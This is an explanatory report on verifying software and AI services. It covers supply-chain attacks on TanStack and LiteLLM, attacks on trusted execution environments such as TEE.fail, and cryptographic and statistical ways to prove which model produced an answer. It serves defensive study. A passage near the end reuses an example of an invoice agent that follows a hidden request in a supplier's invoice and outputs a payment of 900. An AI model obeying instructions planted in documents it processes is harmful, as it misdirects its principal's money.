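The attestations on TanStack's malicious packages were genuine. They correctly recorded that GitHub's hosted machines had built the packages from TanStack's repository, using the release workflow on the main branch. Several reports said the attestations met Build Level 3, the highest build level in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. If those reports were right, the framework's strongest guarantee had failed.

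SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. At that level, a hosted service builds the package and the provenance is signed. This protects against an impostor who registers a similar package, because the impostor cannot obtain an attestation that names the real repository. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another:

- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
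- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to persist in a later build's environment or influence it.

According to the maintainers, the TanStack attack violated all three rules, and a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache poisoning. They say that users must trust every developer who can influence the build at Level 2, while at Level 3 they trust the platform.

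SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but TanStack's evidence supports them. TanStack found that the attack needed three weaknesses together: a trusted workflow that ran an outsider's code, a cache shared with the release job, and an identity token that code in the job could read. Isolating the cache would have stopped the attack. The reports that claimed Level 3 treated a valid attestation as evidence of isolation, but a valid attestation doesn't show how well the builder separates its jobs, so users have to find that out for themselves.

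Reaching SLSA Level 3 on GitHub also shifts some of users' trust to whoever controls the shared workflow that developers must call instead of writing their own. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge this, and also that the unsafe trigger on TanStack's size-measuring workflow falls outside their framework.

Most importantly, they admit that provenance does not show "whether what ran was the code the producer intended to run". If an attacker had put malicious code in a component that TanStack's release job legitimately downloads, isolation between builds would not have removed it. On a Level 3 platform, that code could not have reached the signing key, but it could have altered the package before the platform signed it. The attestation would then have accurately described the build of a malicious package. Similarly, a signature on model weights does not show what the model learned in training.

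### The expected builder and the failed runs

SLSA's maintainers advise users to specify the builder and source they expect, rather than accept any package with a valid attestation. This check would catch a package built on an attacker's own machine, but it would not have caught TanStack's malicious versions, because they came from the expected builder, repository and workflow, and the check does not cover the code that ran inside the job.

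Both jobs that published malware ended with the status "failure", a visible anomaly because a failed release should not publish anything. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check this status. The maintainers argue that an alert on publication from a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes.

TanStack's timeline suggests that such an alert could have been even faster. The first job ended eight seconds after its packages appeared, so an automatic alert could have gone out by 19:21, about five minutes before the second batch. Instead, TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says this took about 20 minutes, but its timeline dates the first public report to about 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared.

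Even with an alert, TanStack could not have removed nearly all of the packages itself, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it. TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove them, which it says added hours during which people could still install the malware.

npm could turn the alert into enforcement by holding each new version until its release job succeeds. That would have stopped these uploads, but an attacker whose malware did not break the tests would pass. TanStack counts the broken tests as luck. It also points out that trusted publishing, once configured, involves no review of individual releases, so any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a token and publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* describes developers' concern that one compromised workflow can do this for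 every package tied to the repository.

### LiteLLM and the stolen publishing token

Seven weeks earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of LiteLLM without using its release workflow. LiteLLM routes requests to many model providers and often holds an API key for each, so one infected installation can give attackers keys for several providers to resell.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February 2026, when someone stole a credential from Trivy's build system. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, began replacing its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to replace nearly every release of Trivy's GitHub add-on. The altered add-on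 copied secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw nothing unusual.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identified three faults in their build process. It did not pin the version of the Trivy scanner, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read the PyPI token.

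On 24 March, the attackers used that token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. PyPI accepted both because the token was valid. The source code on GitHub remained clean, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that GitHub had no release for 1.82.8.

FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, found the malware by accident. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thinks the theft might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

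The damage went well beyond LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

### How long the March packages were available

Published estimates of how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available range from about 40 minutes to three hours. LiteLLM said in its *Security Update* (2026) that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but warned anyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00. Willison reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) that Daniel Hnyk had counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes using PyPI's download data. Trend Micro put the time to quarantine at about three hours.

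PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best evidence of how long the packages could be downloaded, because PyPI imposed the quarantine that stopped the downloads. PyPI received the first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the packages 1 hour 12 minutes later. *Incident Report* gives the total exposure as 2 hours 32 minutes; the extra minute is presumably due to rounding. The 40- and 46-minute figures cannot be right, because both periods ended before anyone had reported the malware to PyPI.

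The three-hour estimate is more accurate. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload, while PyPI's figure implies about 13:11. According to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's later time of 16:00 is when the company and PyPI had finished deleting the packages.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, two and a half times Hnyk's total. The correction matters to anyone checking their own machines, because someone who installed LiteLLM at noon would be outside a 40-minute window but could still have received the malware.

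### A check that separates the two attacks

An installer that refuses every package without a valid attestation from the project's own repository and release workflow would still have accepted the malicious TanStack versions. It would have refused the malicious LiteLLM versions, because an attacker with only a stolen PyPI token cannot produce an attestation from LiteLLM's workflow.

LiteLLM's users could not have applied this rule in March, because the company was still publishing with a stored token and the rule would have rejected its genuine releases. It adopted trusted publishing afterwards. Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing library, claimed in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". This is reasonable if the attack vector means a stolen PyPI token. But Mozilla.ai also claimed that nobody could use a compromised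 developer account to publish a malicious package, which attackers did to LiteLLM in October 2026.

By then, LiteLLM had also started signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to a particular office laptop could normally publish a release. But that week, the company had temporarily relaxed the rule so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

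The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of what happened next. In May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system ended up in a public repository. Staff marked the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked that one. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain the organisation owner's GitHub token, and later obtained two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the attacker started a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

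The attacker also changed the workflow to take its code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff had said they wanted signatures to let users verify that a release came from LiteLLM, and this one did come from its pipeline. The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters, and The Vanguard USA cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads.

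Unlike TanStack's attestations, the build record for LiteLLM's container image contained a visible error. Help Net Security reports that it named the lookalike repository as the source. Software that required an exact match with the expected name would have rejected the image, although a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

### Rebuilding packages and delaying installation

Another way to test a package is to have an independent party rebuild it from the project's public source code, using separate machines and a separate cache. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, anyone can compare the digests of the two packages. SLSA's maintainers note that a poisoned original would not match a clean rebuild. Users can also avoid the original pipeline by installing the rebuilt copy.

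Rebuilding the packages from their official source and comparing the results with the published versions would have exposed all three attacks, if someone had done it before users installed the packages. TanStack's official source did not contain the malware. LiteLLM's source was clean in March, and IT-Administrator reports that the official source for the October version was clean too. But many builds are not reproducible, because they include details such as the time of the build, so a mismatch does not always indicate an attack.

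Rebuilding also cannot detect malicious code that is already in the official source. In the Amazon Q attack, the outsider's text was in the repository, so an independent rebuild would have reproduced it. SLSA has separate requirements for source code, which call for a record of whether a change went through the required review. A user who demanded that evidence could have rejected Amazon's unreviewed change, but TanStack's official source would still have passed.

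The checks would have had the following results:

| Check before installation | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid signature or attestation exists | Refused, if genuine releases have one | Accepted | Accepted for the signed container image |
| The record names the expected source | Refused, if genuine releases have such a record | Accepted | Refused for the container image |
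| An independent rebuild matches | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Users can also protect themselves by not installing new versions immediately. A lock file lists the exact version and digest of every package a program uses, and the installer refuses anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and fetched the latest one each time. A lock file would have protected those users, unless they updated it while the malicious version was available. In that case, the lock file would have recorded the malware's digest, and the malware would have passed every later digest check.

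PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore recently published versions, such as those less than three days old. This gives other people time to find any malware before the installer accepts it. Three days would have been enough for both LiteLLM attacks, which PyPI stopped within hours. It would probably have been enough for the TanStack attack as well, since researchers identified the malicious packages the same evening.

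The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so some update tools skip the cooldown for those. A cooldown protects users only if somebody finds the malware before it ends, and in March the discovery depended on a bug that crashed an engineer's computer.

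## Attested hardware: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the TEE.fail attack

An independent rebuild can show what a package contains before anyone installs it, but users of a remote AI service can't inspect the software because it stays on the provider's server. Attested hardware lets them check it remotely. The server's processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded, and the user's device verifies that statement before sending a request.

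### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that shuts out even the machine's operating system and administrators. The AEGIS router handles decrypted messages in one. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's software never receives. Current server designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), so operators can run ordinary programs without rewriting them. SGX, an older Intel design, protects a single program.

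A remote user also needs evidence that the isolation exists. As *πCreds* (2026) explains, the manufacturer embeds a signing key in each device, and the device signs its output together with a measurement, which is a digest of the code it has loaded. Leaving out minor fields and differences between makers, the signature on the report is

σ = Sign(H(software) ‖ version ‖ pk ‖ r, K)

K is the chip's private key, and the version is the version number of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The program inside the TEE creates a key pair and puts the public half, pk, in the report. The user's device supplies r, a fresh random number.

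The device follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with those it accepts, and rejects outdated firmware. If these checks pass, it encrypts its request with pk. Without pk in the report, a dishonest host could show the user a genuine report from one machine and have them send their data to another.

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, so the protected area must include them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The two chips encrypt the link between them, the user verifies a report from each, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

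The user still has to trust the manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an AMD user has to trust that the company put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and ships firmware without exploitable flaws, but doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software.

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It built the original servers around its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request from an iPhone reaches one of them:

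1. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public log. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove a release without detection.
2. The iPhone asks for available servers. Its message leaves out the user's identity and passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.
3. A load balancer, a program that spreads work across servers, returns a small group of them.
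4. The iPhone validates each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
5. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. If none passed, it does not send the request.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Because the check in step 4 comes before step 5, a server running altered software never receives the user's question, so it cannot falsify the answer. A program on the user's phone enforces the check, and Apple has published the program's source code, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains. The attestation covers all code on the server, and Apple protects the model's files with the same integrity mechanism as the operating system.

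This design also limits what an outsider can do with an administrator's stolen login. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, and they run only code that Apple has signed. An attacker who obtained Apple's code-signing key could sign a malicious release, but iPhones would not send data to servers running it unless the release also appeared in the log, where outsiders could see it.

However, outsiders may not be able to examine the software immediately. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. The phone can block unlogged software at once, but a malicious release that has been logged might handle requests for weeks before researchers find it.

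Apple's threat model, its list of the attackers a design should withstand, includes people with physical access to a server. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine and activating a tamper switch. Its staff inspect the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process, and the server gets a certificate only after this inspection.

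Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from an undetected compromised server, through what it calls target diffusion. If a phone encrypts a request for k of n servers, chosen without regard to the user, and an attacker controls one server, the chance that the attacker can read that request is about k/n. With 10 servers chosen from 10,000, that is one in a thousand. The attacker cannot steer a particular person's requests to the compromised server, because the load balancer has no information identifying the user.

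### How TEE.fail extracted keys

Most companies that offer protected AI services use chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on these chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

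The attacker needs physical access to install the interposer and must also control the server's operating system. An attacker who owns the server can install it openly. Others could smuggle it into a data centre, since *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

The researchers did not break the encryption algorithm. They exploited the fact that server chips encrypt memory deterministically:

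C = E(K, address, data)

With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who has learned which ciphertext stands for "yes" at one address can recognise "yes" whenever it appears there again, without knowing the key. Intel's signing software processes its secret number in small pieces, and each piece determines which table entry the software reads from memory. The researchers could reconstruct an attestation key from a single signature by recognising the ciphertexts of those entries.

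Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), their encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. Intel dropped this protection when it moved SGX to servers. Chuang and colleagues note that the encrypted memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte in that move. Intel has indicated that an update cannot restore the protection on existing processors.

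### What the researchers took from each maker

The results differ among the three manufacturers. On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, which defeated both SGX and TDX. The server's status was "UpToDate", so a user checking its report would have had no reason to suspect anything.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues broke the confidentiality of an SEV-SNP virtual machine by extracting signing keys from a program running inside it. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide the signals on the memory bus. The researchers do not report extracting AMD's own attestation keys.

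The researchers defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking its GPUs directly. Goodin explains that NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to the virtual machine using the GPU. A dishonest host can therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside a forged Intel report. The researchers did this with two applications, including a language model interface, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A user of such a service would believe that the hardware protected their conversation, while the host could read it and rewrite the model's answers.

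The researchers report no test on Apple's servers. They say the attack affects nearly all server TEEs with commercially available hardware, but Apple builds its servers for its own use, so that description does not cover them. The researchers also did not directly test Secure Memory Encryption, an AMD feature that Cloudflare uses to protect data on stolen servers, though Goodin reports that it is also deterministic. Without tests, we cannot conclude that either system would resist the attack.

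### Why a stolen key is worse than one compromised machine

An attacker who compromises a server can read and change what passes through it, but one who extracts its attestation key can also sign a report for any other computer, claiming that it runs whatever software they choose. According to Goodin, that computer doesn't even need an Intel processor. *πCreds* concludes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

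The theft also affects people who never use the compromised server. If a user's device accepts any report that leads back to Intel, its security depends on the physical protection of every server whose reports it would accept. Suppose there are n such servers and each has an independent probability p of losing its key. The probability that an attacker has at least one key is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50,000 servers has a one-in-10,000 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is over 99 per cent. In practice, an attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home. Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft, and reports forged with it look the same as real ones.

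Target diffusion would fail in the same situation. It works at Apple because an attacker who controls one server among 10,000 cannot add more. An attacker who could forge identities could add thousands of fake machines and receive a large share of the requests.

### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with controls such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. An Intel spokesman said that fully protecting memory against physical attack would significantly increase the cost of ownership.

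There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks, because encrypting a terabyte of memory with a value that changes on every write would slow the server down, and large cloud companies already guard their buildings. The exclusion is harder to defend when the marketing contradicts it. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic said in a post on confidential AI services that TEEs include protections against physical attacks. He counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing or false assurances.

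A customer who rents a protected server in someone else's building therefore still has to trust the host, at least not to tamper with the hardware, which is less protection than the sales material may suggest. The TEE is meant to withstand an outsider who has taken over the host's operating system, and an administrator working remotely. TEE.fail requires opening the machine and controlling its software, and the building's owner can do both. A dishonest technician might be able to as well, and Goodin raises the possibility that a government could order a cloud company to attack its own customers' machines.

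The report also does not show where the machine is. TEE.fail researcher Daniel Genkin told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether the machine is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". A customer who chose a well-guarded cloud may still be connected to a machine outside it.

Checking the machine's location would close that gap. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added a check that a machine runs in Google Cloud, described in *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, in which users accept only processors on a list of individual units known to be in secure places. Both rules stop attackers from using their own servers unless they can also forge the evidence of location, but someone inside an approved building could still install an interposer.

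### Software attacks in 2026

Several attacks published since then do not require physical access to the machine, so the makers cannot treat them as out of scope. In January 2026, *StackWarp*, from the German security research centre CISPA, described a flaw in AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors that lets an attacker undermine the integrity of a protected virtual machine without reading its memory. This could let an attacker change an AI service's answer even though the conversation stayed encrypted.

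In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that manipulates how AMD's chips route memory while the machine starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100 per cent success rate.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) went further on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors, with a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's design gives each firmware version its own key, so a report from updated firmware should prove the machine has the latest fixes. But someone with the seed can also derive the updated version's key and use it to sign a report for a machine that lacks those fixes.

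Some claims of key theft are less serious than others. In March, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies said he had extracted an SGX key from Gemini Lake, an older Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to systems without its latest fixes and recommended settings, and that he was using vulnerabilities it had already addressed.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 14 September 2026) reported another physical attack, in which a small device silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor reads the old encrypted data as if it were current. This is a replay inside the computer, like the payment order that arrives twice with a genuine tag. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists replay among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects, but Chuang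 and colleagues say that server TEEs no longer protect against it. DDRop supports their claim, at least where the attacker can reach the memory modules.

### Patches and a second root of trust

Manufacturers can repair many software flaws. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes a five-month review of TDX that Intel and Google carried out in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities from that review. The worst could open a protected virtual machine to debugging while it moved between servers, giving the host full control over it. Intel sent customers a fix between September and December 2025, before the flaws became public in February 2026.

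Intel then started what it calls a TCB Recovery, which lets users check through attestation whether a server has the update. Remote users can enforce the patch this way only if their software refuses servers that report the old version and if the attestation key is still secret.

AMD, too, has begun to exclude fewer kinds of physical attack from its threat model, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. But *TEE Anchor* says that replacing deterministic encryption requires changes to the processor's hardware, so servers already in use will remain exposed to interposers.

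Apple now depends on some of the same hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announced that Apple's most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. Google Cloud lists its own Titan security chip among its protections.

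If these checks work as described, a stolen Intel key would not be enough to pass off an attacker's own server as part of the service, because the server would be missing from the ledger and the attacker would also need a second vendor's signature. The checks would not detect an interposer in a machine already on the ledger, because both vendors' reports would be genuine. Against that attack, Apple would be relying on Google's guards and on target diffusion. Apple also said the service would reach its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period, so early users did not necessarily have all of them.

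### Flawed software and hostile inputs

A sound attestation identifies the software but does not show "that the code is correct", as *AMD SEV-SNP* puts it. If the measured program mishandles a malformed request, an attacker can exploit the fault after the processor has taken its measurement. TDX takes this measurement when the virtual machine launches, so the report would still show the approved digest after the attack. Apple tries to limit the damage by preventing its servers from loading new code while they run and by isolating the part that first processes incoming data. It also pays researchers to find flaws in the published software, though attackers can search it too.

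Hostile text can work even if the program has no flaw. Suppose the company moves its invoice agent into a TEE, and B's invoice again contains the hidden request for 900. The hardware, firmware and measurement all pass the company's checks. The model runs exactly as its developer built it and outputs a request to pay 900. The processor would sign the same report if the output were a request to pay 100.

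## Proofs that a given model produced an answer

A customer who pays for one model usually cannot tell from the answers whether another produced them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed. It could send requests to a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, skip some of the model's layers or reuse its answer to a similar question. A dishonest API router could also switch models, and an intruder on the provider's server could change the answer itself. Only the router and the intruder are third parties, but the customer cannot tell any of these cases apart.

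Attested hardware could expose some of these changes, but the customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the server. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the customer doesn't have to trust either. The provider proves mathematically that a particular set of weights produced the answer, and the customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

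### How a proof of inference works

The provider has to prove the statement

y = f(W, x)

where x is the request, W is the model's weights, f is the calculation that the model performs and y is the answer.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights W, a short fingerprint that fixes them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) requires a commitment to be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, so that the provider cannot later claim it stood for different weights.

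Next, software translates the model into equations between whole numbers. Suppose one step divides 20 by 8 and rounds down. The provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the equations require 20 = 8q + r, with r between 0 and 7, so only q = 2 and r = 4 fit. For steps that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the software uses look-ups in a fixed table.

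For speed, proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number p, which can let a dishonest prover pass off a wrong answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses p = 2,130,706,433. Dividing 20 by 8 gives a quotient q = 2 and a remainder r = 4, so 8q + r = 20. But if 8q + r only has to leave the same remainder as 20 after division by p, then q = 266,338,306 and r = 5 also pass, because they give 20 + p. The system therefore limits the size of the numbers in every equation so that none can wrap around p.

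A large model produces far too many equations for the customer to check individually. The provider instead encodes its calculation as polynomials, commits to them and evaluates them at points chosen at random. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. If the challenge is one of N equally likely numbers, a false claim survives the check with a probability of at most

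d / N.

Sable draws most of its challenges from about 2^124 possibilities, so with d = 1,000 the probability would be below 2^−114. The provider must commit before it learns the challenge, because otherwise it could construct a false polynomial that is right at that one point.

Finally, the customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the request they sent and the answer they received. If a router has changed the answer from "pay 100 to B" to "pay 900 to B", the provider's proof does not match it.

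Balan and colleagues define the properties that make such a check useful. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement, and soundness means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. Practical systems provide slightly weaker soundness, since a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power or extraordinary luck might succeed. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31.

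### FlashProve and its rivals

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate from *TOPLOC* that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days at that rate. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but once the answer is complete, a prover can process all its tokens in one pass, as Sable does.

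On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype with a technical paper. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Their main results were:

| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
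|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Verification on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| GPU time compared with normal processing | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed of 110 tokens a second includes both prompt and answer tokens, and Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches it by proving 24 requests together. At that rate, a batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the Llama model's name, cites a proving time of 58.8 seconds. By default, each proof covers only one generated token. FlashProve can also check every token of an answer, but against a looser standard.

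Other systems were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's comparison, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, though the systems and test conditions varied widely.

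Sable handles longer texts than FlashProve. It proved 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 tokens a second, and one processor core verified the proof in 19 seconds. But the proof is 134.8 MiB, more than seven times the size of FlashProve's, and it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

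FlashProve generates its proof after the answer, in a separate process. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that an altered answer can therefore reach the user before anyone detects the change. The company's payment software could wait the 80 seconds or so it would take to prove and check one request. If it refused to pay until the check had passed, it would stop the router's payment of 900. Someone chatting with an assistant would probably not wait that long for each reply.

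### Why honest answers can fail an exact check

Computers normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The order in which a server's chips add up such sums can change with the hardware or with the number of requests they process together. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* explains that a tiny difference can also send a token to another part of a mixture-of-experts model, which produces quite different probabilities. If two words are almost equally likely, the model may output a different one on another machine, and that may change the rest of the answer.

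FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving a version of the model that uses only integers and gives the same result everywhere. The provider then has to serve that version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the FlashProve team checked 192 stored floating-point answers, and none matched the integer version's top-ranked tokens at every position.

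Solberg quotes FlashProve's finding that the two versions of the model preferred different tokens at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts. If each token had an independent 93.2 per cent chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full less than once in 1,000 attempts. Real tokens are not independent, but a long answer still has many chances for a mismatch.

Such a mismatch means that an honest provider running its normal service often could not produce a valid proof. This does not violate completeness, which covers only the integer model. Switching to the integer version has drawbacks too. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original did at 86.3 per cent of positions, and was 8.3 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. FlashProve's looser policy accepts some tokens that the integer model did not rank first,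 but the proof then gives less assurance about the exact answer.

### Statistical tests for a swapped model

A customer who cannot get proofs can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for the small variations that honest providers introduce, then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely under the real model. With a few hundred queries, which cost only cents, it could detect a provider that swapped the model for 10 per cent of requests. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services in its main comparison.

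A cheating provider can adapt to such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that the provider could recognise test questions and answer those with the real model, or mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends questions that resemble ordinary traffic.

Even a good test assesses only the service as a whole. If the provider used the wrong model for 30 of 300 requests, the customer may learn that something is wrong but not which 30 answers to distrust. A tester who never asked the agent to pay anyone could also miss a router that altered only payment orders.

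### Rechecking a sample of answers

Anyone who has a model's weights can check an answer by running the model again. TOPLOC makes this practical across different machines by storing a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker then looks for a close match. TOPLOC reports no false positives or negatives in its tests. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they would need an auditor who does.

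To save money, the auditor can recheck a random sample. If the auditor rechecks a fraction s of all answers and an attacker alters m of them, the probability of rechecking at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

With s = 1 per cent, a single altered answer has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one of 100 altered answers is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and it rises to 95 per cent with about 300. These figures assume that the recheck always recognises an altered answer and that the attacker cannot predict the sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that the operator commit to its records before the checker chooses which to inspect, so that the operator cannot alter the chosen records afterwards.

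Sampling can deter cheating even when it misses most cases. Cankaya cites the rule that the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, must exceed the expected gain. Changing B's payment from 100 to 900 gains 800, so with a 1 per cent chance of detection, that loss would have to exceed 80,000. This may deter a provider with contracts and a reputation to lose, but it will not deter an outsider who takes the money and disappears. The company that made the first altered payment has lost 800 even if a later check catches the attacker.

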